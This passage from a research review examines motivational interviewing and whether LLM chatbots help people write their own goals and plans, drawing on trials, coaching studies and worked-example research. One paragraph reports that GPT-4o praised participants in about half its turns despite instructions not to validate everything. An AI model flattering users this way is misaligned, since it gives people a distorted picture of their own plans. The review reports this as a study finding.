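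Most comparison groups, however, received little or no help. Only a few trials can isolate what motivational interviewing adds, because they gave the comparison group an equally intensive programme without it. Their average effect on total activity was 0.43, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.93. Zhu and colleagues correctly report this as no evidence of a difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. For moderate to vigorous exercise, the effect was 0.02, based on only two comparisons.

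The benefit was also much smaller in trials with longer follow-up.

| Time since the start | Total physical activity | Moderate to vigorous activity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 4–6 months | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 7–12 months | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| More than a year | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Half of the programmes lasted three months or less, so the later figures mostly describe the effect that remained after the counselling stopped. The decline may look steeper than it was, because each row pools a different set of trials. Trials that measured total activity after more than a year averaged about 1,000 participants, compared with about 90 for those that measured it within three months. Small trials in this field tend to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Zhu and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for total activity and very low for more strenuous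 activity.

Motivational interviewing is most established as a treatment for drinking and drug use. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) covers 93 trials with 22,776 people, most of whom had between one and four sessions. In the table, positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be zero.

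| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

The second row is the most relevant to advice, because usual treatment included telling people to stop drinking or taking drugs and giving them educational material. Motivational interviewing did about as well as this overall, but slightly worse straight afterwards. In the third row, the comparison group got reading material and a chance to ask questions, but no counselling. Motivational interviewing had a small advantage over this that did not fade, although only three trials followed people for the long term. The medium- and long-term results from this comparison are the only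 ones for substance use in which the reviewers had even moderate confidence.

Other trials are too few or too small to change this conclusion. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* (2025), a review of help for people experiencing homelessness, found a reduction of 0.27 standard deviations across three studies, with an interval that just includes zero. In one trial, the benefit appeared late instead of fading. *The effects of motivational interviewing on patients with comorbid substance use* followed 135 patients from a psychiatric emergency unit, half of whom had two sessions on top of usual treatment. The groups hardly differed in the first year, but after two years the patients who had received the sessions reported using substances on about seven fewer days a month than the others.

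Trials of motivational interviewing don't establish that drawing out people's reasons for change works better than telling them what to do, because the counsellors could also give advice. In many trials, researchers also never checked whether the counselling really was motivational interviewing.

### From the counsellor's words to the client's behaviour

According to the theory, skilful counselling produces change talk, and change talk leads to change. Magill and colleagues tested each link by pooling 36 studies, with 3,025 participants, in which researchers had coded recorded sessions statement by statement. Most of the studies concerned alcohol or drugs. They measured each link as a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

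| Link | r |
|---|---|
| More skills the method recommends → more change talk | 0.55 |
| More skills the method recommends → more sustain talk | 0.40 |
| More behaviour the method discourages → more sustain talk | 0.16 |
| More change talk → risky behaviour later | −0.01 |
| More sustain talk → risky behaviour later | 0.19 |

The first two figures are high partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. They also show that good counselling brings out both sides of the ambivalence. Change talk alone didn't predict what people did later, while sustain talk predicted worse results. The researchers therefore also looked at the balance between the two:

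share of change talk = change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk)

Counsellors who kept more closely to the method had clients with a higher share of change talk (r = 0.11), and those clients later engaged in less risky behaviour (r = −0.16). Both correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak. If both were causal, multiplying them would give an effect of about 0.02, so change talk could explain very little of what the method achieves. Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory describes. Ratings of counsellors' empathy did not reliably predict outcomes, though nearly all the counsellors in these trials were empathetic.

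The evidence against unsolicited advice is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. The 0.16 in the table combines it with confrontation and warnings, and the trained, closely supervised counsellors in these studies rarely did any of the three. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a counsellor may start giving advice when the client keeps finding reasons not to change.

A more basic objection is that change talk may only show who was going to change anyway. Someone who has already put a swimming bag in the car will speak warmly about swimming and then go, whatever the counsellor does. In one trial, clients who were using substances two months later had produced more sustain talk than other clients in the first fifth of the session, before the counsellor had much time to influence them.

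Defenders can reply that counsellors demonstrably affect what clients say next. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed more than 6,000 statements by patients with schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, 58% of replies were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. When they asked about both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. Affirmations and reminders that the patient was in control led to a neutral reply nine times out of ten. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026) found much the same in addiction treatment, where questions and reflections about changing drew out change talk but more general supportive statements did not.

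This reply is weaker than it seems, because most people will politely give reasons to change if a counsellor asks for them. That doesn't mean they will act on those reasons. A better test would randomly vary how counsellors respond, then measure both what clients say and what they later do.

Researchers have also studied which kind of statement matters most, with mixed results. In a 2003 study of drug treatment, Paul Amrhein and colleagues found that statements of strong commitment near the end of a session predicted success a year later. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review, describes 54 sessions with homeless adolescents in which commitment statements did not predict outcomes, but saying that they didn't want to change or couldn't predicted continued use. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going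 to do*, also concluded that some kinds of statement are more informative than others.

Even if change talk doesn't cause people to change their behaviour, an assistant could use it to judge whether someone is ready to plan. It would be only a rough guide for any individual, since a correlation of 0.16 leaves more than 97% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Sustain talk may be a more useful signal, because a user who keeps explaining why a plan won't work probably doesn't need a better plan yet.

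### Can language models do it?

Without tailored instructions, models tend to give advice too soon. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change*, cite research in which models pushed people to act while they were still deciding whether to change. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, found that a tailored prompt reduced GPT-4's inappropriate advice (d = 0.26). With that prompt, GPT-4 handled advice better than human therapists did but remained slightly worse overall. The researchers measured quality by how good users would perceive the counselling to be.

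The most careful test of skill in motivational interviewing comes from a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues recorded 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients for *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026). They had the three best of ten models from an earlier round write a new reply at each point where the psychiatrist had spoken. Two raters then scored every version on a standard scale for human counsellors, without knowing who had written it. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, and the models offered at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2.

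In a separate test on scripted sessions, two other psychiatrists tried to tell the models' replies from a colleague's and were right 56% of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts came from a model, so answering "AI" every time would have been more accurate.

These scores overstate the models' skill in several ways. The psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words long, while the models' were between 27 and 46. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" is sometimes the most natural and helpful response, yet it earns nothing on the scale. The patients' words were also fixed in advance, so no model had to deal with the consequences of its own replies. At one point the psychiatrist asks a man whose father drank heavily whether he had wanted to do the same, and the man says no. Gemini's version replaces the question with a remark about a disturbing memory, and the same "no" follows.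 When other researchers had GPT-4o hold 45-minute conversations with actors, it was rated only 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5, though with a simpler prompt.

The two measures on which the models beat the psychiatrist most clearly may also not matter much. In Magill and colleagues' analysis, the proportion of complex reflections was barely associated with the share of change talk (r = 0.05), and the ratio of reflections to questions had no reliable association with it.

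Bak and colleagues tested a model on 26 adults who were undecided about changing their diet. Participants had at least two worries about their diet and thought they might improve it within six months, but had no plans to do so in the next 30 days. Each person had two conversations of about ten minutes, one with an ordinary version of Llama 3 and one with a version given instructions and examples from motivational interviewing. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately.

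The ratings rose after both conversations, but clearly more after the counselling version. People's knowledge of diet and views of the risks did not change. In the last third of the conversations with ordinary Llama, the researchers counted 20 instances of sustain talk. With the counselling version, they counted no sustain talk and 19 statements of commitment. One participant complained that ordinary Llama wrote too many long paragraphs and asked too few follow-up questions. Another felt uncomfortable when the counselling version asked how eating so much sugar fitted with the person they wanted to be, but said it made them take the problem more seriously.

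The counselling version also corrected mistakes, recommended changes and broke large goals into small steps, so the study is better evidence for advising after listening than for asking instead of advising. Participants reported their commitment by answering a single rating question, minutes after talking to a program that had encouraged them to answer it favourably. Nobody recorded what they ate that week.

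The meta-analysis *How can interventions increase motivation for physical activity* found that programmes that raised people's intentions more also tended to raise their activity more. But behaviour usually changes much less than intention does.

Jha and colleagues recommend testing models on simulated clients before moving to trials with patients. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses simulated clients. These have tended to be unrealistically agreeable, and they can't show whether a model's counselling changes what people do afterwards. To find that out, researchers would need to randomly assign real people to either the model or an assistant that spends as much time giving plain advice, then measure their physical activity for at least a year, since that is when the effect of human counsellors seems to disappear.

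## Can an AI help with planning and leave the user as author?

A chatbot can ask good questions and still write the plan itself once the user has answered them. Several teams have built chatbots that leave more of the work to the user, and some have tested them against an ordinary online form. A form is a demanding comparison because it also leaves the user as the author and costs almost nothing to run.

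### Comments on a draft, or ideas for one

For *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, 543 UK adults each chose a personal goal, such as running a marathon, getting a promotion or learning Python, and wrote an if-then plan for it on their phones. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five chatbots:

- The control chatbot sent two fixed messages explaining what makes a good goal and a good if-then plan, and people typed in their own.
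- The guidance chatbot led people through the task one step at a time, using a script and no language model.
- The suggestions chatbot followed the same steps, but GPT-4o supplied three examples at each one, tailored to the person's goal.
- The feedback chatbot also followed the steps, but GPT-4o checked each answer and asked about anything missing before moving on.
- The full chatbot combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

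The feedback chatbot's instructions show one way to keep the user as the author. They required GPT-4o to ask one targeted question at a time, offer no examples, and add nothing new when it summarised the goal. If the returning exerciser planned to swim "this evening", the chatbot would point out that this was vague and ask for a more definite moment, but the user would have to come up with "when I leave work".

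Raters scored each goal for a clear time frame and a measurable outcome, and each plan for its if-then form, a suitable action, a time and a place.

| Average score | Control | Guidance | Suggestions | Feedback | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Plan quality (0–4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Commitment (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
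| Intention to act | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

Splitting the task into steps improved goals and plans without any AI. Feedback improved them much further, raising plan quality by about 1.3 standard deviations over guidance alone (calculated from the published averages). Tailored suggestions improved neither goals nor plans. Plans were slightly worse with them, though the researchers tested only for an improvement. Adding suggestions to feedback made goals a little more specific, but the researchers treat this result with caution because they ran many tests.

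The guidance chatbot gave everyone general examples, and the suggestions chatbot replaced these with tailored ones. The result for suggestions therefore shows only that tailoring the examples added little, and leaves open whether examples help.

The result somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the chatbot asked for much the same things that the raters scored. The raters gave zero to any plan without an if-then link, even a specific one like "I will run tomorrow at 6pm." Still, a chatbot that detects missing elements can get people to fill them in themselves.

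### Better plans and weaker intentions

People who used the full chatbot had much better plans than the control group but weaker intentions to carry them out (d of about 0.5, again calculated from the averages). They were also less committed to their goals. The paper's main text calls this drop non-significant, but its appendix reports a clearly significant drop of 0.24 points, which fits the group averages.

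The researchers suggest that the more elaborate chatbots may have left people feeling less in control. If so, the suggestions chatbot, which offered people ideas, might be expected to lower commitment more than the feedback chatbot, which was told not to offer any. But commitment was almost identical in the two groups, so supplying ideas doesn't seem to be what lowered it.

The researchers also suggest that commitment may fall because people see what a goal requires once they make it specific. Someone may be keen to get fit until they work out that this means leaving the office on time every Tuesday and Thursday. Lower commitment could then be more realistic, and could spare people from pursuing a goal they don't really want. Participants had no help choosing their goal, and the researchers recommend that a chatbot help with this before it asks for dates and numbers.

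People felt more human contact with the chatbot versions that used a language model, and those who felt more contact were also more committed. In the researchers' mediation analysis, this offset about a quarter of the drop in commitment that the full chatbot otherwise caused.

All the ratings came immediately after a session of ten to fifteen minutes, and nobody checked what people did next. A better if-then plan should make action more likely, and a weaker intention should make it less likely, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

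### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and US, to set three career goals for the coming month, and later contacted them again. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group typed in their goals without support. The second answered written questions about their career so far, what work gave them energy, their priorities and their constraints, then checked whether they wanted each goal or only felt they ought to have it. The third discussed similar topics with "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and worked out their goals in the conversation. The written exercise took at least twenty minutes and the conversation about twenty-two.

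Two weeks later, people rated how much progress they had made. The analysis covers the 323 who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. In the table, positive effect sizes favour the chatbot, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Chatbot against no support (d) | Chatbot against questionnaire (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks | 0.33 | 0.08* |
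| Felt accountability, same day | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks | 0.29 | 0.09* |
| Willingness to recommend the system, same day | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Users liked the chatbot far more than the questionnaire, but they made hardly any more progress with it. A company that compared the two by same-day ratings would conclude that the chatbot was much better. By the follow-up, even the ratings no longer differed reliably.

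The chatbot may still have a modest advantage that the trial was too small to detect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in progress runs from −0.19 to 0.35. The comparison may also be biased against the chatbot. Of the 84 people who dropped out during the first session, 53 were doing the questionnaire, and those who stayed for its compulsory twenty minutes may have been unusually determined.

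The chatbot and the questionnaire differed most clearly in *felt accountability*, the sense that one will have to answer to someone for one's actions. Leon asked follow-up questions, expressed interest in people's progress and arranged a later check-in. People who felt more accountable reported more progress, and Schimpf and colleagues estimate that the chatbot raised progress by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale through felt accountability (interval 0.04 to 0.31). Like the estimate for ownership in Chi and colleagues' experiment, this one rests on a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise felt accountability.

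Accountability also has little to do with authorship. In self-determination theory, swimming on Tuesday because someone will ask about it on Wednesday is close to external regulation. In this trial, people who felt more accountable were no more likely to have goals that suited their interests and values (r = −0.01). In the chatbot group, the feeling of accountability faded within two weeks, so it may help people start more than continue.

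The three groups did not differ in self-concordance. Schimpf and colleagues think this is partly because everyone had chosen their own goals, which left the chatbot little to improve. The conversation did give people more say over what their goals were about. Leon's instructions were to put the user's priorities first, even if these lay outside work. An AI model later classified 40% of the chatbot group's goals as being about something other than a career, most often health and fitness, compared with 13% in the unsupported group and 11% in the questionnaire group. Chatbot users with at least one such goal had higher self-concordance than those with only career goals (d = 0.44), but their progress was no better. This finding was exploratory, and people who set goals outside work may differ from the rest in other ways.

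### When a chatbot keeps asking for a decision

Another trial of career planning found that a chatbot did slightly worse than written questions. Young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, an obstacle to tackle and three steps to take, and then imagining their future. Some answered written questions, and others discussed the same topics with GPT-4o. In the larger of the trial's two studies (224 people completed it), the GPT-4o group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. The standardised differences were all below 0.1.

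To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns from the two studies (*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, 2026). In the larger study, the model praised people in about half of its turns, although its instructions told it not to validate everything they said. This praise was not linked to how people fared. But people ended up more doubtful when the model had more often asked them to settle on one option.

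Participants entered each decision on the form once, and it accepted any answer. In one conversation, by contrast, GPT-4o asked a participant to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs. The participant preferred to combine them. GPT-4o agreed this made sense, then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would start by seeking advice, perhaps the following week. The participant had worded the whole plan, but GPT-4o had set aside their first answer.

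This is a correlation among 107 people. Those who hesitate get asked again, and they may have grown more doubtful anyway, though the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting how often a chatbot asks for a decision and letting users decline. The feedback chatbot in the five-way experiment also kept people at each step until they gave a complete answer, so similar pressure could explain some of its users' weaker intentions, but no one has tested this.

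### What users say about chatbots that mostly ask questions

*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared coaching styles using five AI coaches built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A *directive* coach offered advice from the start. Two *interrogative* coaches gathered a lot of information before recommending anything. Two *facilitative* coaches asked some questions, made a timely recommendation and asked what the user thought of it. Each pair had a basic version and an expert version, and the expert versions drew on interviews with human coaches and put more emphasis on motivation.

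Each of 31 participants picked a realistic problem to do with sleep, fitness, habits or everyday life, discussed it with all five coaches and then ranked them. About two-thirds ranked a facilitative coach first. The two facilitative coaches were in the top two for 61% and 58% of participants, the directive coach for 42%, and the interrogative coaches for 35% and 3%. Participants ended most of their conversations with the interrogative coaches before they reached a natural end, but did so in only about a fifth of their conversations with the other coaches.

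One participant said that a long run of open questions followed by a single suggestion made the conversation feel "one sided". Another had to steer the coach back to the original topic. But one person "really liked the questions" from one coach because they went deeper into why the problem mattered, and another appreciated that a coach had focused on stress at work when the complaint was about waking at night.

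Users therefore seem to object more to questions whose answers the assistant doesn't use than to questions in general. An assistant that asks the exerciser which evenings are free can use the answer in its next message, for example by pointing out that two of the three sessions fall on consecutive days. If it moves straight on to another question, the user can't tell whether the answer made any difference.

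Preferences also varied with experience. Among people who had used chatbots a fair amount, 29% liked the directive coach best, while nobody with less experience did. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that experienced users are used to chatbots that give advice straight away. The difference could also be chance, because so few participants were inexperienced.

Nobody recorded whether participants acted on these conversations. The rankings show which coach people enjoyed and found useful on the day, and the career-coach trial shows that such opinions can reveal little about progress. A coach that helps someone define a goal well may not earn a better rating, because users' scores for how specific, measurable and realistic their goals had become did not predict their satisfaction.

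### An AI's draft against a plan from a menu

Among these chatbot studies, only *Bloom* (Jörke, Genc and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour without relying on self-reports. The researchers gave an exercise app to 54 Apple Watch owners with low or moderate activity levels and followed them for four weeks. Both groups made a weekly plan, received reminders and watched a flower grow on their phone's lock screen as they completed the activities.

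In one group, a GPT-4o chatbot called Beebo asked people about their motives, constraints and preferences, drafted a plan for the week and revised it until they agreed to it. They could also change it later, by hand or by asking Beebo. The other group answered the same reflective questions in writing, received no reply, and put together a plan from a menu. The study therefore compared an AI draft that people could edit with a plan they built themselves.

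Both groups became much more active. They took an average of 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. These gains can't all be credited to the app, because every participant used some version of it, they had volunteered and received at least $126, and the earlier months ran from late winter into spring, when people may walk less.

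The study found no sign that the AI's help made people more active. The Beebo group's daily steps rose by 692 fewer than the menu group's, with a rough interval from 1,540 fewer to 155 more. The Beebo group's activity held up better from week to week, but this difference was also uncertain. Jörke and colleagues designed the study mainly to learn about people's experiences and say that detecting small differences would have taken hundreds of participants.

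Beebo did produce more varied plans, with an average of 3.8 kinds of activity compared with 2.5 in the menu group. People completed 87% of the activity time in these plans, compared with 83% in the menu group. The completion rate is hard to interpret because an undemanding plan is easier to complete.

In interviews, participants in both groups mostly credited the weekly plan, the flower and the reminders with keeping them on track. Beebo's users also valued its help when a plan ran into trouble. When rain got in the way, one person talked to Beebo and came up with the new idea of walking around a shopping mall. Beebo's users also spoke in more detail about how their attitudes had changed. Their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the menu group, but Jörke and colleagues did not test the survey differences for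 statistical significance. They attribute the changes in attitude more to Beebo's encouraging, uncritical manner than to the personalised plans. They hope these changes lead to more exercise in the long run, but four weeks is too short to tell.

Some participants objected to Beebo leaving decisions to them. One complained that it accepted whatever they proposed, when a human trainer would have pushed them to do more. Another felt that it was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Users spent more than five times as long in the app with Beebo as without it, but time in the app was a poor guide to activity, just as satisfaction was a poor guide to career progress.

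### Which studies isolate authorship?

Chi and colleagues compared people's own goals with goals that an AI wrote and nobody could change. The studies of more collaborative help each lack some part of that comparison.

| Study | Who wrote the goal or plan | Evidence of action | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* | The user, in every group | None | Guidance, tailored suggestions and feedback |
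| Schimpf and colleagues | The user, alone or in conversation | Self-reported progress after two weeks | A conversation against a form or no support |
| Nepal and colleagues | The user, alone or in conversation | None | A conversation against a form |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Mostly the AI, after differing amounts of questioning | None | Coaching styles |
| Jörke and colleagues | AI draft with user edits, or the user from a menu | Watch data over four weeks | All the AI features together |

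Users kept the most control in the five-way experiment, but it didn't record whether they acted on their plans. *Bloom* has the best data on what people did and varied who drafted the plan, but Beebo's group also had a coach to talk to, personalised reminders and written summaries of their progress. If drafting the plan for people reduced their activity and this extra encouragement increased it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

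An older study comes closer to isolating the effect of authorship. *Personalization Revisited* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2015) proposed helping people realise what matters to them so that they can tailor a service themselves, instead of having a system guess their needs. According to Jörke and colleagues, people who answered reflective questions and then set their own weekly exercise plan were more motivated and took more steps than people who received automatically personalised plans. The difference in steps, a measure of real behaviour, supports scaffolding over supplying a finished plan. But the scaffolded group both reflected on their needs and wrote their own plans, so either could explain the benefit. The automatic plans also predate today's language models, which can take account of a sore knee or a late shift if the user mentions it.

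Involving the user in stages may not be enough to make the result feel like theirs. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people received a completed AI analysis for a professional task and others developed one with the AI step by step. The two groups felt similar ownership of their work (g = −0.08), and both felt less ownership than people who used an ordinary chatbot. The experiment did not test personal plans, so the finding may not apply to them.

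None of these studies compares what people do after each of three kinds of help: receiving a finished plan, editing an AI's draft, and writing their own plan with an AI's questions and feedback. This comparison matters because an editable draft is easy to offer and, if people edit it, might combine the AI's knowledge with the user's choices.

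## When is a finished plan the better help?

Writing a plan takes the user time and effort, and an expert might have written a better one. The effort is probably worth it when the plan depends on the user's motivation and knowledge of their own life, but many plans don't depend on either.

### Plans the assistant can carry out

Users no longer have to carry out some plans themselves, because personal agents (AI systems that work across a user's apps and accounts) can do it for them. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, each have a cloud computer and a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keep working after the user has left. They ask for approval before taking sensitive actions. OpenAI made them available on a cheaper subscription in December 2026, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini,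 2026).

An agent could compare pool memberships for the returning exerciser, fill in the application and put three sessions a week in the calendar. Whether the user feels ownership of this plan matters little, because they only have to check and approve it. But they still have to do the swimming themselves, so it helps to separate the parts of a plan that an agent can carry out from the parts that only the person can.

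### Tasks people do once

A task that people do only once requires little persistence, so motivation has less time to fade. Some of the best evidence that doing such a task for people can help comes from research on the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), which American students must complete if they want federal help with college costs. The form had more than 100 questions when Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2009) studied it in *The Role of Simplification and Information in College Decisions*.

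The researchers worked with H&R Block, a chain of tax-preparation offices, and randomly assigned low-income clients to three groups. For the first group, software copied details from clients' tax returns into the financial aid form, and a tax professional went through the remaining questions with them. This took about eight minutes, and the office then offered to file the form. The second group received a personal estimate of their aid, a list of local tuition prices and encouragement to apply on their own. The third received a general brochure.

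The table compares the first group with the third, using figures from J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*.

| Participants | Filed the form: brochure | Filed the form: with help | Enrolled in college: brochure | Enrolled in college: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students dependent on their parents | 39.9% | 55.6% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
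| Self-supporting adults new to college | 16.1% | 42.8% | 9.5% | 11.0% |

The personal estimate had no measurable effect without help with the form. The people who received it knew what they could gain, but they still had to do the paperwork.

Dependent students whose families had help with the form at a tax office were 8 percentage points more likely to stay in college for at least two years, even though they had to do the college work themselves. Doing one step for people therefore doesn't necessarily weaken their effort afterwards. Among the self-supporting adults, however, filing rose by 26.7 points and enrolment by only 1.5, so the form was evidently not the main thing keeping most of them out of college.

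The experiment did not include a group that was coached through the form, so it can't show that completing the form for people works better than coaching them. The answers were also mostly facts about income and family, which leave little room for personal choice.

### Expert content and costly mistakes

Someone who takes several medicines can't work out by reflection which ones to keep apart, and the law sets the deadline for a legal appeal. Users who write these parts of a plan themselves can at best reproduce what an expert or an official notice would have told them. They may also be almost as likely to follow a supplied schedule as one they wrote. In the antibiotics trial described earlier, patients were about equally likely to finish their tablets whether they wrote a plan or received one.

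When a mistake would be serious, there is more reason to use the most reliable source, which may not be the assistant. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the US tax agency's own chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the agency's preliminary guidelines call for tax firms to do due diligence on what AI produces. Tax firms employ people who can do this, but a user given a plausible medication schedule often can't check it, and may have asked the assistant for that reason. The assistant should take the times and doses from the prescription, show the user where each came from, and refer the user to a pharmacist about anything doubtful.

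### When time or energy is short

Helping users build their own plans also takes time, and many people gave up on the long questionnaire in the career-coach trial. Someone with a fever, or a train to catch in half an hour, has even less patience for questions.

Chi and colleagues accept that handing mental work to a tool isn't harmful in itself and can make a difficult task manageable. They see a risk when people hand over the thinking that would have helped them understand a goal and commit to it. A sick person who asks what to eat today gives up very little of that kind of thinking.

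Research on teaching describes a similar tension, called the "assistance dilemma", in which too much help can improve a student's immediate performance but reduce how much they remember later. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a paper on AI mathematics tutors, recommends giving answers fast enough for students under homework pressure and making it easy to get help with the exact step that confused them. An assistant could similarly give an exhausted parent a plan for this evening and leave the family's weekly routine for another day. This is an argument by analogy, since neither the career-coach trial nor the research on tutors tested finished plans on people who were ill or exhausted.

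### Committed people who lack a method

Wang and Liu distinguish *outcome uncertainty*, being unclear about what you want to achieve, from *action uncertainty*, not knowing which steps will get you there. Someone who has entered their first marathon and has never trained for one has mainly action uncertainty. Asking them about their values won't help them decide how far to run in week six. Most of a training plan would also be new to them, so Chi and colleagues' objection that outside detail tells people nothing new doesn't apply.

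Educational psychologists have studied a similar choice for decades by comparing students who solve problems unaided with students who first study a *worked example*, a problem with its solution written out step by step. Beginners usually learn more from worked examples. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) pooled 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations.

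This seems to contradict the generation effect, in which people remember more of what they produce themselves. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller proposed in *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity* (2015) that the better method depends on how many pieces of information a learner has to consider at once. People can hold only a few new pieces in mind. A beginner who attempts a complicated problem uses up this capacity on trial and error, while a worked example leaves some of it free for learning the method. Simple material doesn't overload the learner, so producing the answer helps.

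The researchers tested this on 33 pupils aged about ten in Chengdu, China. The pupils first studied eleven geometry formulae, such as the area of a parallelogram. Half then tried to write the formulae down from memory, while the others reread them. Later that day, they all moved on to finding the area of shapes made from two simpler ones, which requires about twenty connected pieces of information. Some worked through four problems alone, and others got two of the four as worked examples.

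Pupils who had written out the formulae remembered more of them (d = 0.96), but pupils who had studied worked examples did better on the complicated problems (d = 0.65). Each difference was about 13 percentage points (calculated from the published test statistics).

The researchers ran a similar experiment with 36 pupils aged about thirteen who had learned the material a year earlier. These pupils did better without the supplied answers on both kinds of task. They already knew how to handle the simpler shapes, so the shape problems involved only about three pieces of information for them. Psychologists call this change the *expertise reversal effect*. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) attributes it to the effort experts waste when detailed guidance makes them process information they already know.

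The experiments were small, and the older pupils differed from the younger ones in more than their knowledge of geometry. Better evidence for the reversal comes from studies that trained the same people over time. *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, a review, describes one such study on writing equations for electrical relay circuits. People learned more from worked examples at first, but more from exploring after further training. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants also found that students who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support (d = 0.505), while those who knew a lot learned more with less support (d = 0.428).

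People can also outgrow scaffolding. In another study in the review, students learning to write learning journals did better with prompts in the first semester, but by the end of the semester, those without prompts were doing better.

### How far classroom results apply to personal plans

These experiments measured whether students could solve problems they were required to attempt. A runner with a training plan can choose to skip a run. The results are therefore relevant to how good a plan a novice can produce, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the novice will follow it.

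The runner can also benefit from a training schedule without learning to design one, so in this respect a finished plan is more attractive than a worked example. Understanding the schedule becomes useful when something goes wrong, such as a missed week, because the runner has to know which parts they can change.

An assistant could encourage this understanding by explaining its choices or by asking users to explain them. The evidence on asking is mixed. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* argues that students learn from full solutions only if they explain the steps to themselves. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to explain the steps. Giving a short reason next to each step, such as why a rest day follows the long run, is probably safer.

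Whether a novice needs a finished plan also depends on how closely its parts are connected. In a marathon schedule, the weekly distance, the long run and the rest days all depend on one another, so a novice who changes one may spoil another. A plan to swim on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday has few such connections, and the returning exerciser can easily write it. The same person can also be a novice at training and an expert on their own week, which is a reason to divide the planning between the user and the assistant.

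### How much better must a finished plan be?

A simple formula describes the trade-off:

value = quality if carried out × chance of being carried out

Here quality means how much good the plan does if the person follows it. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, people acted on 1.95 of the three goals they had written and 1.43 of the three that GPT-5.2 had written, or about 65% and 48%. The two kinds of goal have equal value when

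quality of AI's goal × 1.43 = quality of own goal × 1.95

quality of AI's goal ÷ quality of own goal = 1.95 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.36

A supplied goal must therefore do about 36% more good, when someone acts on it, than one the user sets. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published test statistic, is 20% to 55%.

Suppose the exerciser would gain 100 points from following the eight-week schedule and 80 from following their own plan. At these rates, the schedule is worth 48 points on average and their own plan 52. If bad pacing reduced the gain from following their own plan to 60 points, its average value would fall to 39 and the schedule would be the better choice.

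The 36% figure depends on several assumptions:

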